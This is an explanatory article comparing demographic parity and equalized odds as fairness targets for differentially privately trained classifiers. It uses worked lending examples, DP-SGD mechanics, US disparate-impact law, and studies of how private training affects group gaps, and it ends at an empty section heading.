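# Demographic parity and equalized odds as fairness targets for differentially private models

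## Private training and the two fairness criteria

A classifier is a program that learns from past cases to make a yes-or-no decision about new ones, such as whether to grant a loan. Group fairness requires its decisions to treat groups of people, such as men and women, alike in some measurable respect. Differential privacy limits how much the trained classifier can reveal about any one person in its training data. Demographic parity and equalized odds are two common definitions of group fairness, and a developer who wants a classifier to be both fair and private usually has to choose one of them.

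Suppose a lender has features X (income, debts, years in work), a group A, and a true outcome Y for each past applicant, where Y = 1 means the applicant repays and Y = 0 means the applicant defaults. The classifier produces a decision Ŷ, where Ŷ = 1 means approval. Real lenders rarely learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid, but we assume here that Y is known for everyone.

### Demographic parity and equalized odds

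The selection rate of a group is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the same for every group a.

Equalized odds requires equal rates among people with the same true outcome:

Equalized odds requires P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) to be the same for every group a, both for y = 1 and for y = 0.

When y = 1, the quantity is the true positive rate, the share of a group's repayers whom the lender approves. When y = 0, it is the false positive rate, the share of the group's defaulters who are approved. Equal opportunity requires only the true positive rate to be equal across groups, so people who repay must have the same chance of a loan in every group, but people who default need not.

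Suppose the lender's 1,000 applicants and its decisions look like this:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Repayers (base rate) | 480 (60%) | 80 (40%) |
| Approved (selection rate) | 472 (59%) | 78 (39%) |
| Repayers approved (true positive rate) | 408 of 480 (85%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Defaulters approved (false positive rate) | 64 of 320 (20%) | 18 of 120 (15%) |

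A group's base rate is the fraction of its members whose true outcome is positive. People with the same group and true outcome form a cell, so this lender has four cells. The smallest contains the 80 repayers in group 1.

Trained models almost never meet either criterion exactly, so researchers measure how far off they are. The demographic parity gap is the largest difference in selection rate between any two groups, here 59 − 39 = 20 percentage points. The equalized odds gap is the largest difference between groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate. Here the true positive rate differs by 10 points and the false positive rate by 5, so the gap is 10 points. The two criteria can conflict when base rates differ between groups, as they do here.

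Published figures do not always follow these definitions. *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning* (Lowy, Razaviyayn and Gupta, 2022) gives a measure of demographic parity violation that compares each group with the whole population instead of with the other groups. The lender approves 55% of all applicants, so the same decisions score 16 points on that measure, not 20. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) calls a classifier γ-fair if its true and false positive rates each differ by at most γ between groups, which is the same as an equalized odds gap of at most γ. Its algorithms, however, compare every group only with group 0, so with three or more groups, the rates of two other groups could differ by as much as 2γ.

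Demographic parity means that the decision is statistically independent of the group, and equalized odds means that it is independent of the group given the true outcome. Lowy and colleagues define the criteria this way, which also works for decisions with more than two values. These definitions are why some authors call demographic parity "independence" and equalized odds "separation". Demographic parity has the most names, and the survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) lists statistical parity, equal acceptance rate, benchmarking and "group fairness" among them.

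Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace demographic parity and equalized odds to research on educational and employment tests that followed the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. In 1971 Darlington briefly described the condition that test scores have zero correlation with group, which is recognisably demographic parity. Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973. In 1976 Petersen and Novick considered equal true positive and equal true negative rates together, which amounts to equalized odds, though they were exploring the concept and not recommending it. This research had largely stopped by the end of the 1970s.

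In machine learning, *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009) posed the problem of finding an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given binary attribute. Later papers more often credit *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which defined statistical parity as the condition that the people who receive a given decision have the same demographic make-up as the population. The names "equalized odds" and "equal opportunity" come from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016).

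### Differential privacy

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017) give the original definition of differential privacy, which they first called "indistinguishability", in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of a 2006 conference paper. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have since used it, according to the US standards agency NIST.

The definition compares two datasets that differ in one person's data; the literature calls them neighbours. A randomised algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

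Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

In the lender's case, M is the whole training procedure and its output is the trained classifier. ε and δ form the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. Leaving δ aside, one applicant's data can make any outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely at ε = 0.1, 2.7 times at ε = 1, and 148 times at ε = 5. The 2006 definition had no δ. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) describe δ as the probability that the plain guarantee may break, and prefer it to be smaller than one divided by the number of records.

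The factor limits how well an attacker can guess whether an applicant was in the training data. Suppose an attacker inspects the classifier and wrongly answers "yes" for 1% of absent applicants. With δ = 0 and ε = 1, the attacker can rightly answer "yes" for at most 2.7% of applicants who were present. At ε = 5 the same calculation gives 148%, so it sets no limit. This can overstate the risk, because a single (ε, δ) pair can fail to rule out highly accurate attacks that do not exist, as Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*.

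Some authors take "differ in one person's data" to mean that one record is added or removed, while others take it to mean that one record is replaced. A replacement is one removal plus one addition, so an algorithm with budget ε under the first definition is guaranteed only 2ε under the second. Two papers that both report ε = 1 may therefore be describing different privacy guarantees.

The guarantee also allows learning about people in general. Dwork and colleagues use the example of Alice, a smoker. A differentially private study can still find that smoking is associated with lung disease, and anyone who knows that Alice smokes can then conclude that she is at high risk. They would have reached the same conclusion if Alice had not taken part in the study.

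The abbreviation "DP" can confuse readers because it has two meanings in this literature. In Lowy and colleagues' paper, and in the names of most private algorithms, it stands for differential privacy. Elsewhere in fairness research it stands for demographic parity, so a "DP gap" is a difference in selection rates.

### Sensitivity and noise

Algorithms become private by adding random noise to a quantity. The amount of noise depends on the quantity's sensitivity, which is the most that one person's data can change it. Say the lender wants to publish the number of repayers in group 1, which is 80. Adding or removing one applicant changes that count by at most 1, so its sensitivity is 1.

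The Laplace mechanism adds noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its scale is the sensitivity divided by ε. With ε = 0.5, the scale is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.8, so the lender might publish 83.1. The published figure is within 6 of the true count 95% of the time. If the true count had been 79, each possible published figure would have been at most e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times more or less likely, which is the bound the definition requires with δ = 0. The noise does not depend on how many applicants there are, so a count of 80,000 would need the same amount.

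The Gaussian mechanism instead draws noise from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is σ times the sensitivity. For a single use with ε below 1, Abadi and colleagues cite the condition that δ must be at least (4/5)·exp(−(σε)²/2). For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ must be at least about 9.5. For a single count, this is worse than the Laplace mechanism, because the noise has more than three times the standard deviation and the nonzero δ weakens the privacy guarantee.

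The Gaussian mechanism can add much less noise than the Laplace mechanism to long lists of numbers, and training a model means releasing very long lists. The Laplace mechanism measures one person's influence as the sum of the absolute changes over all entries, and the Gaussian mechanism measures it as the Euclidean length of the change. If one applicant can shift a list of 10,000 numbers by a Euclidean length of 1, the absolute changes can total 100. At ε = 0.5, the Laplace noise on each entry then has a standard deviation of about 283, while the Gaussian noise still has a standard deviation of 9.5.

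Much of what follows relies on two general properties of differential privacy. First, under composition, running an algorithm with budget ε₁ and then one with budget ε₂ on the same data uses a total budget of at most ε₁ + ε₂. Second, anything computed from a private output alone stays private without using more of the budget. The lender may therefore move the approval threshold of a private credit score, provided it does not go back to the applicants' records to choose it.

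### One step of DP-SGD

At each step, ordinary training takes a random batch of examples and computes the gradient of the loss, the direction of parameter change that would increase the loss fastest. It then moves the model's parameters slightly in the opposite direction. DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in its now standard form, limits how much any single example can contribute to that move and adds Gaussian noise to mask the contribution that remains.

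In a small example, a model has two parameters and trains on a batch of four applicants, with a maximum gradient length C = 1 and a noise scale σ = 1.

1. The program computes a separate gradient for each applicant. Say these are (3, 4), (0.3, 0.4), (0, −2) and (−0.6, 0), with lengths 5, 0.5, 2 and 0.6.
2. It clips them, dividing each gradient g by max(1, ‖g‖/C). The first shrinks to (0.6, 0.8) and the third to (0, −1), while the other two are short enough to stay as they are.
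3. It adds up the clipped gradients, which gives (0.3, 0.2). Without clipping the sum would have been (2.7, 2.4), mostly the work of the first applicant.
4. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC = 1 to each entry. A draw of (0.5, −0.9) turns the sum into (0.8, −0.7).
5. It divides by the batch size to get a noisy average, (0.2, −0.175), and moves the parameters against it. With a learning rate of 0.1 they change by (−0.02, +0.0175).

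Clipping limits the sensitivity, which is the most any one applicant can change the sum, to C, so the program can set the noise level without examining the data. In this toy batch, the noise is larger than the signal and flips the sign of the second entry. Batches in practice are much larger, which reduces the noise in the average. Its standard deviation is σC divided by the batch size, so it falls from 0.25 with four applicants to 0.001 with a thousand.

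One noisy step proves little, because training takes thousands and each spends some of the budget. Simple addition would make the total enormous. Abadi and colleagues therefore devised the moments accountant, which tracks the whole distribution of the privacy loss more closely and also takes account of the fact that a small random batch leaves most people out. In their example each batch holds 1% of the data, σ is 4, δ is 0.00001 and training runs for 10,000 steps. The best earlier method of accounting gives ε ≈ 9.34 and the moments accountant gives ε ≈ 1.26, for the very same training run. Their theorem also shows how the noise has to grow: in proportion to the batch's share of the data and to the square root of the number of steps, and in inverse proportion to ε. (The proof assumes that each example enters a batch independently at random. Implementations often shuffle the data and cut it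 into batches, which is close but not identical.)

Clipping and noise usually reduce accuracy. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the result is highly sensitive to the clipping threshold, the noise, the learning rate and the batch size. The loss of accuracy can also be larger for some groups than for others.

### Attribute-only and full-record privacy

DP-SGD, as described so far, gives full-record privacy, which protects an applicant's features, group and outcome together. Much of the work on private and fair training gives a weaker guarantee. Jagielski and colleagues call two datasets neighbours if they differ only in one person's group. An algorithm that satisfies the (ε, δ) inequality for all such pairs has attribute-only privacy. It hides whether an applicant belongs to group 0 or group 1, but it may reveal their income or whether they defaulted.

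Attribute-only privacy is a narrower guarantee, so it requires noise only in computations that use group membership, A. A classifier that the lender trains on X and Y alone satisfies it with no added noise. Counting the applicants in each cell does require noise, because the counts depend on A. If one applicant's group changes from 0 to 1, one cell loses a person and another gains one, so the list of cell counts has a sensitivity of 2.

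The reason for protecting this one attribute is mostly legal. Measuring or shrinking either gap requires knowing which applicants belong to which group. Deleting the group column does not remove this need, because other features can predict the missing attribute, as Hardt and colleagues note. Yet Jagielski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that US rules barred the use of race in developing or deploying consumer credit models, and that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricted or prevented even the collection of racial data.

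Earlier researchers had proposed secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method that lets a regulator holding the group data and a lender holding the rest train a model together without the lender seeing anyone's group. Jagielski and colleagues object that this protects the inputs but not the result. A support vector machine, for example, consists of some of its own training points, so if race is one of the features, the lender can read those people's race from the finished model. Jagielski and colleagues keep the division between lender and regulator but require the model itself to be differentially private in A.

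The lender may still be able to work out an applicant's race. If postcodes in its area perfectly predict race, a private model can reveal that pattern, and the lender already has the postcodes. The guarantee prevents the lender from learning much more about an applicant than it could have inferred if that person had declined to state a race.

A budget of ε = 1 for the group attribute gives a much weaker privacy guarantee than ε = 1 for the full record, so accuracy figures for the two are not comparable. Lowy and colleagues mainly protect only the group attribute, but they show that their method extends to all features and advise companies concerned about their customers' other data to use that extension.

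## Choosing between demographic parity and equalized odds

When groups have different base rates, a classifier can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only if its decisions are statistically independent of the true outcome.

### Selection rates and base rates

Everyone the lender approves is either a repayer or a defaulter. Write TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate. A group's selection rate is then

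selection rate = TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate).

For group 0 in the earlier table this gives 0.85 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.59, which matches the 59% there.

Under equalized odds both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, so their selection rates can differ only because their base rates do. Subtracting one selection rate from the other leaves

demographic parity gap = |TPR − FPR| × difference in base rates.

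A classifier that meets equalized odds also meets demographic parity if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, and otherwise fails it. When TPR equals FPR, the lender approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate, so its decisions are no better than chance at telling them apart.

*An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy* (Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues, 2023) cites the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan for the result that demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity cannot all hold together. Predictive parity requires that the same share of approved applicants repay in each group. According to the paper, when group and outcome are correlated, enforcing more than one of these criteria may leave no feasible model, or only a trivial one that performs poorly.

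The conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds depends on the true outcome being yes-or-no. Suppose instead that 20% of applicants in group 0 default, 40% pay late and 40% pay on time, while in group 1 the shares are 30%, 20% and 50%. A lender that approves 10% of those who default, 50% of those who pay late and 90% of those who pay on time approves 58% of each group. This useful classifier meets both criteria, but only because these particular numbers happen to give the two groups equal approval rates.

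Developers usually aim for small gaps, not gaps of exactly zero, and the same algebra shows how small both can be. Let S, T, F and b be a group's selection rate, TPR, FPR and base rate. Then

S₀ − S₁ = b₁(T₀ − T₁) + (1 − b₁)(F₀ − F₁) + (T₀ − F₀)(b₀ − b₁).

The first two terms are a weighted average of the differences in TPR and FPR, so their sum cannot be larger than the equalized odds gap. The demographic parity gap and the equalized odds gap must therefore add up to at least (TPR − FPR) × the difference in base rates, using either group's rates. If base rates differ by 30 points and one group has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%, the two gaps total at least 21 points. A developer who wants both gaps below 5 points has to accept a much less accurate classifier.

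All this also applies to private models, which can look fairer than they are. Suppose privacy noise lowers a classifier's TPR from 80% to 60% and raises its FPR from 10% to 30% in both groups. With base rates of 50% and 20%, the demographic parity gap falls from 21 percentage points to 9, but only because the lender has become worse at telling repayers from defaulters.

### Two classifiers for the same applicants

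Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups. Half of the applicants in group 0 would repay, compared with a fifth in group 1. Classifier 1 has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% in both groups, so it meets equalized odds. It approves 45% of group 0 and 24% of group 1.

Classifier 2 makes the same decisions as classifier 1 about group 0. In group 1, it also approves 210 of the 760 applicants whom classifier 1 rejects, chosen at random, which raises the group's selection rate to 45%.

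| | Group 0, either classifier | Group 1, classifier 1 | Group 1, classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| Repayers approved (TPR) | 400 (80%) | 160 (80%) | about 171 (85.5%) |
| Defaulters approved (FPR) | 50 (10%) | 80 (10%) | about 279 (34.9%) |
| Approved (selection rate) | 450 (45%) | 240 (24%) | 450 (45%) |
| Defaulters among the approved | 11% | 33% | 62% |

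The 760 rejected applicants in group 1 are 40 repayers and 720 defaulters. A random 210 of them will include about 11 repayers and 199 defaulters on average, which gives the rates in the last column. Classifier 2 therefore has a demographic parity gap of zero and an equalized odds gap of about 25 points. (A fairness regulariser, a penalty added to the training loss when the chosen criterion fails, would be zero for classifier 1 under equalized odds and zero for classifier 2 under demographic parity.)

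The 11 repayers gain from the switch to classifier 2. The 199 defaulters get money they wanted, but also a debt they cannot pay and probably a damaged credit record. The lender loses money unless it earns 18 times as much from a repaid loan as it loses on a default. Another 29 repayers in group 1 still get no loan.

Nobody in group 0 is worse off if the lender can make more loans. If it has money for only 690, the number classifier 1 approves, equal selection rates mean 345 loans per group, so group 0 loses 105. If the lender takes these loans from group 0 at random and gives them to randomly chosen rejected applicants in group 1, about 93 applicants in group 0 who would have repaid lose their loans, while five or six of the new recipients in group 1 would repay.

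Random selection satisfies demographic parity, but it is a deliberately bad method. Demographic parity also allows a lender with a good scoring model to approve the rejected applicants with the highest scores instead. At best, the lender would find all 40 remaining repayers, but it would still approve 170 more defaulters, because group 1 has only 200 repayers and the lender must approve 450 people.

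Equal opportunity, the weaker criterion that requires only equal TPRs, does not conflict with demographic parity here. The lender could keep approving 160 repayers in group 1 and approve 210 more defaulters. Both groups would then have a TPR of 80% and a selection rate of 45%, but the FPR in group 1 would be about 36%. This is a poor result for the lender and for most of the people it approves in group 1, and a developer who reports only the TPR and selection rate would miss it.

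### The case for each criterion

The main argument for equalized odds is that it permits a perfect classifier. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) gives this as the motivation for the criterion. If the lender approved exactly the people who repay, the TPR would be 100% and the FPR 0% in every group. The same decisions would violate demographic parity, because they select 50% of group 0 and 20% of group 1. To equalise the rates, the lender must reject repayers in group 0, approve defaulters in group 1, or do some of each, which results in at least 300 errors among the 2,000 applicants.

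Hardt and colleagues also argue that equalized odds gives developers an incentive to look for features that predict repayment directly. The criterion allows a decision to be correlated with the group only through the true outcome, so developers cannot use group membership as a stand-in for repayment. It also penalises a model that works well only for the majority. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (Xu, Du and Wu, 2020) repeats this point and adds that people who qualify for a good outcome should have an equal chance of being recognised as qualified.

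Equalized odds makes accuracy equal across groups among repayers and among defaulters separately, but overall accuracy can still differ. Classifier 1, for example, correctly classifies 85% of group 0 and 88% of group 1. Hardt and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they write that equalized odds makes accuracy equally high in all groups.

Equalized odds also rules out the careless selection in classifier 2, because approving rejected applicants at random in one group raises that group's FPR. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues call this failure "laziness", where a model identifies good candidates in the privileged group but fills the other group's places at random.

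The usual objection to equalized odds is that it treats recorded outcomes as correct. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues note that if a university has historically discriminated against a group, a model that meets equalized odds on its past admissions can continue that discrimination.

The same thing can happen in lending. Suppose that 320 people in group 1 are reliable, but the lender recorded a default after one missed payment in group 1 and after three in group 0, so 120 of the 320 appear in the records as defaulters. Classifier 1 approves 160 of the 200 recorded repayers. If it treats the 120 like other recorded defaulters, it approves 12 of them. It then approves 172 of the 320 reliable people in group 1, or 54%, against 80% in group 0, but the equalized odds gap calculated from the lender's records is zero.

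Demographic parity avoids this problem because its definition does not involve the outcome. The selection rate in group 1 is 24% whichever records are right, and the gap of 21 points can be measured by counting approvals. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues add that the criterion can keep a model from reinforcing historical bias and can help a disadvantaged group in the short term by starting a positive feedback loop. For example, more loans now could lead to more people having a good credit history later.

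That protection is only partial, because a lender still trains its classifier on the recorded outcomes. Biased records therefore continue to influence which members of group 1 it approves, even if demographic parity determines how many.

The feedback can also be negative. Under classifier 2, 62% of the approved applicants in group 1 default, compared with 11% in group 0. A lender that retrains on those results will have new evidence that group 1 is a bad risk, and a lender hostile to group 1 could produce that evidence on purpose. *Fairness Through Awareness*, the paper that defined statistical parity, introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for this. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues also cite it for the objection that some disparities are legitimate and that demographic parity is the wrong target in those cases.

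Part of this disagreement is moral, and data cannot settle it. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) treats both criteria as special cases of equality of opportunity, the idea that people who are alike in the relevant respects should have the same prospects. Equalized odds treats people with the same true outcome as alike, whereas demographic parity treats all applicants as alike. Under demographic parity, a difference in repayment between groups therefore does not justify a difference in approvals. Someone who thinks group 1 repays less often because of past exclusion may reasonably prefer demographic parity, even if the repayment records are perfectly accurate.

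### Trustworthy labels and missing outcomes

The choice depends first on how the outcomes were recorded. A bank's record of missed payments is fairly good evidence of repayment if the bank applies the same rules to everyone. A manager's rating of an employee is weaker evidence of performance, since the manager may share the bias the developer is trying to remove. COMPAS, a criminal justice dataset common in fairness research, records whether a person was re-arrested, which depends on where police patrol as well as on what the person did. Equalized odds on COMPAS therefore means equal treatment of people with the same re-arrest outcome, and a developer who uses it should be willing to defend that standard.

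The lender must also know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and the examples so far have assumed that it does. In practice, a lender using classifier 1 sees 160 repayments and 80 defaults in group 1, but doesn't learn whether the other 760 applicants would have repaid. The classifier's TPR in that group could be anywhere from 17% (160 out of 920), if all of them would have, to 100%, if none would have, and its FPR is just as uncertain.

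One remedy is to approve a few rejected applicants at random and see whether they repay. Suppose the lender approves 76 of the 760. On average 4 will repay, but 2 or 6 would be unsurprising. Scaled up to all 760, those counts imply 20 or 60 repayers and an estimated TPR of 89% or 73%, when the true TPR is 80%. The lender would make about 72 bad loans and still have an estimate too rough to confirm a gap of 5 points. It can calculate selection rates without this experiment because it already knows whom it approved.

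Selection rates are also available sooner. A lender can compute them on the day it makes its decisions, but may have to wait five years for the outcome of a five-year loan. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues list immediate measurement as an advantage of predictive parity, which seems to be a mistake. Predictive parity compares repayment among approved applicants, so measuring it also requires waiting for outcomes, although not for rejected applicants.

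If outcomes are known for nearly everyone and are trustworthy, equalized odds is usually the better target, because it does not force errors when base rates really differ. If the outcomes are biased or mostly missing, an equalized odds figure may mean very little. The developer can still check demographic parity, but should also look at how the classifier chooses people within each group, since equal selection rates can hide a classifier like the second one above.

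### Selection-rate tests in US law

A developer may also have to satisfy a regulator or a court, and in the United States the traditional legal test starts with selection rates. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer could be liable for a neutral-looking job requirement that disproportionately excluded Black applicants and had no significant relation to job performance. This is called disparate-impact liability, and it does not require proof of intent to discriminate.

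The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) describes how such a claim proceeds under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment:

1. The person suing must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

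The best-known numerical threshold is the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. It is a rule of thumb under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If the two classifiers were screening job applicants and predicting success in the job instead of repayment, Classifier 2 would pass easily. Classifier 1 would fail because it selects 24% of group 1 and 45% of group 0, a ratio of 53%. It would have to select 36% of group 1 to pass.

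The four-fifths rule uses the ratio of selection rates, so a small demographic parity gap does not guarantee a pass. Selection rates of 5% and 3% are only 2 percentage points apart, but their ratio is 60%, below the 80% threshold.

Failing the four-fifths rule does not decide the case. Classifier 1's accuracy would help the employer at the second step, and classifier 2 would be a poor alternative at the third because it selects about 199 more people who fail in the job. The law thus starts with something close to demographic parity and considers true outcomes later, as a defence.

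Federal agencies have largely stopped using the test. Executive Order 14281, issued on 23 April 2025, directed them to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. In credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In a rule of 22 April 2026, effective 21 July, it removed the "effects test", the regulation's name for disparate impact, and declared that the Act does not recognise such liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had ended its enforcement too.

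The CFPB's rule faces at least two lawsuits. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to vacate it. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another suit in that state, which Rouzer (2026) announced on 29 October in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

In employment, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, concluded on 9 June 2026 that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. In its view, disparate impact should serve only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. It also considers aptitude tests and similar procedures presumptively job-related, and would require an employer to show only that a practice rationally serves a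 valid business purpose. In *Griggs*, by contrast, the Court said that a lack of discriminatory intent does not by itself excuse a practice that produces unequal results.

The Guidelines were still in force when the opinion appeared, but the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind its interpretive parts. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the federal government removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations on 31 July.

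Private plaintiffs and states can still bring claims over selection rates. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not amend Title VII or end private suits, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution* notes. For mortgages and other housing credit, the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and that decision stands. For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, whether plaintiffs can bring such claims now depends much more on state law. The National Consumer Law Center's guide for consumer lawyers, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. For these reasons, Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises creditors not to abandon disparate-impact analysis.

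A lender in the United States therefore still has reason to monitor its selection rates, especially in mortgages, but adjusting them is riskier. The revised Regulation B still prohibits intentionally treating applicants differently by race or sex. If the groups are racial, classifier 2 does this when it approves rejected applicants because they belong to group 1. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and regards even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Equalized odds does not avoid the problem, because a lender that sets a different approval threshold for each group to equalise error rates also treats applicants differently by group.

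## Measuring what private training alone does to each criterion

Training a classifier with DP-SGD changes its selection rates and error rates even if the developer enforces no fairness criterion. The demographic parity gap and the equalized odds gap can each widen or narrow, and they do not always move in the same direction.

### Why clipping and noise hurt some groups more

Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov showed in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) that private training can reduce accuracy much more for some groups than for others. *Neither Private Nor Fair* (Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2020) cites one of the 2019 paper's examples, a privately trained gender classifier that was far less accurate on Black faces than on white ones.

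Clipping causes part of the problem. An applicant's gradient is long when the model's prediction for them is badly wrong, and models tend to make more such errors on groups that are rare in the training data. Suppose a batch holds 900 applicants from group 0 with gradients of length 0.5 and 100 from group 1 with gradients of length 4, and, for simplicity, that all gradients within a group point the same way. Without clipping, group 1 contributes 400 of a total length of 850, or 47%. Clipping gradients to a maximum length of 1 reduces its contribution to 100 of 550, or 18%.

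The model then moves mostly in the direction that suits group 0, so its errors on group 1 stay large and clipping keeps removing most of group 1's contribution. Farrand and colleagues suggest that this effect builds up over time. In their experiments, the accuracy gap between women and men grew throughout every private training run but stayed roughly constant in non-private runs.

Noise adds to the problem because it is the same size for both groups. If the noise in each direction has a standard deviation of 5, that standard deviation is about 1% of group 0's clipped contribution in this batch and 5% of group 1's.

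*Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) reviews later work on why private training harms some groups more than others. It cites a finding by Xu, Du and Wu that even an overrepresented group can suffer more if its gradients are longer. It also cites Esipova and colleagues, who identify the change in the average gradient's direction as the main cause. In the example above, clipping both shortens the average gradient and turns it towards group 0.

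Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, derive a similar effect mathematically for a small neural network. They divide the data by class and by whether an example has common or rare features, then prove an upper bound on the network's loss for each combination. The part of the bound that comes from privacy noise is proportional to

σ / (Λ × γ × u),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, γ is the combination's share of the training data, u is the strength of its features and Λ is smaller the more clipping shortens its gradients. Other things being equal, a combination that makes up 5% of the data has ten times the noise term of one that makes up 50%. The result concerns loss, though, and a higher loss in one cell does not determine what happens to either gap.

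### How lost accuracy changes each gap

Classifier 1 from the lending example has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% in both groups, and the base rates are 50% and 20%. The table shows, in percentage points, what happens if privacy noise changes either the TPR or the FPR.

| Effect of the noise | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 0 | 3 |
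| TPR falls to 60% in both groups | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| TPR falls to 60% in group 1 only | 25 | 20 | 1 |
| FPR rises to 30% in group 1 only | 5 | 20 | 13 |

When TPR falls in both groups, the lender rejects another 100 repayers per 1,000 applicants in group 0 and another 40 per 1,000 in group 1. Group 0 loses more approvals because it has more repayers. By the identity from the previous section, the gap in selection rates therefore falls from 0.7 × 30 = 21 points to 0.5 × 30 = 15 points.

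In the last row, the lender approves many more defaulters in group 1, which makes equalized odds much worse. These approvals also raise that group's selection rate from 24% to 40%, close to group 0's 45%, so demographic parity improves.

The difference in accuracy is a poor guide to either criterion. It triples in the second row, although neither gap grows. In the third row it nearly disappears, although both gaps grow. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured accuracy, so their results do not show how selection rates and error rates changed. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues make this objection, and add that some of the experiments created a minority artificially by removing examples.

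### Smile detection at three privacy levels

Farrand and colleagues measured demographic parity and equal opportunity directly. They trained an image classifier to detect smiles in 30,000 pictures from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and varied the share of men from 30% to 0.1%. Half the pictures in each version showed a smile. They used three privacy budgets, ε = 16.2, 4.98 and 1.15, all with δ = 0.000001.

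Stronger privacy reduced accuracy. With 10% men in the data, accuracy fell from 91.7% without privacy to 87.5%, 85.6% and 71.1% as ε decreased. The gaps in demographic parity and equal opportunity both grew when men became very rare, at every privacy level. But the model with the strictest privacy had a smaller demographic parity gap and a larger equal opportunity gap than the pattern for the other models would suggest, especially in the most imbalanced data. Farrand and colleagues show the gaps only in a chart, so their exact sizes are unavailable.

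They suggest that the strictest model's precision fell. Precision is the share of people the model labels as smiling who really are smiling. Lower precision could partly explain this pattern, but it isn't enough to produce it.

Suppose half of the women and half of the men are smiling. If the TPR is 80% for women and 60% for men, the equal opportunity gap is 20 points. The selection rates still match if the FPR is 30% for women and 50% for men, because the model then labels 55% of each group as smiling. In that case, precision is 73% for women and 55% for men.

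If the TPR instead stays at 80% for men and only their FPR rises to 50%, precision for men still falls, to 62%, but there is no equal opportunity gap and the demographic parity gap is 10 points. Farrand and colleagues saw the reverse. Their result requires the model to miss smiling men and wrongly label other men as smiling in roughly equal numbers. They did not report false positive rates, so readers can't check whether this happened.

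That kind of confusion is plausible in the most extreme version, which has only 30 men. With 32 pictures in a batch, only about one batch in thirty would include any men.

Their explanation also depends on smiling and gender being unrelated. If women smile more often in these pictures, the base rates differ, and a less accurate model could reduce the demographic parity gap in the same way as in the lending example.

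### Five datasets with and without tuning

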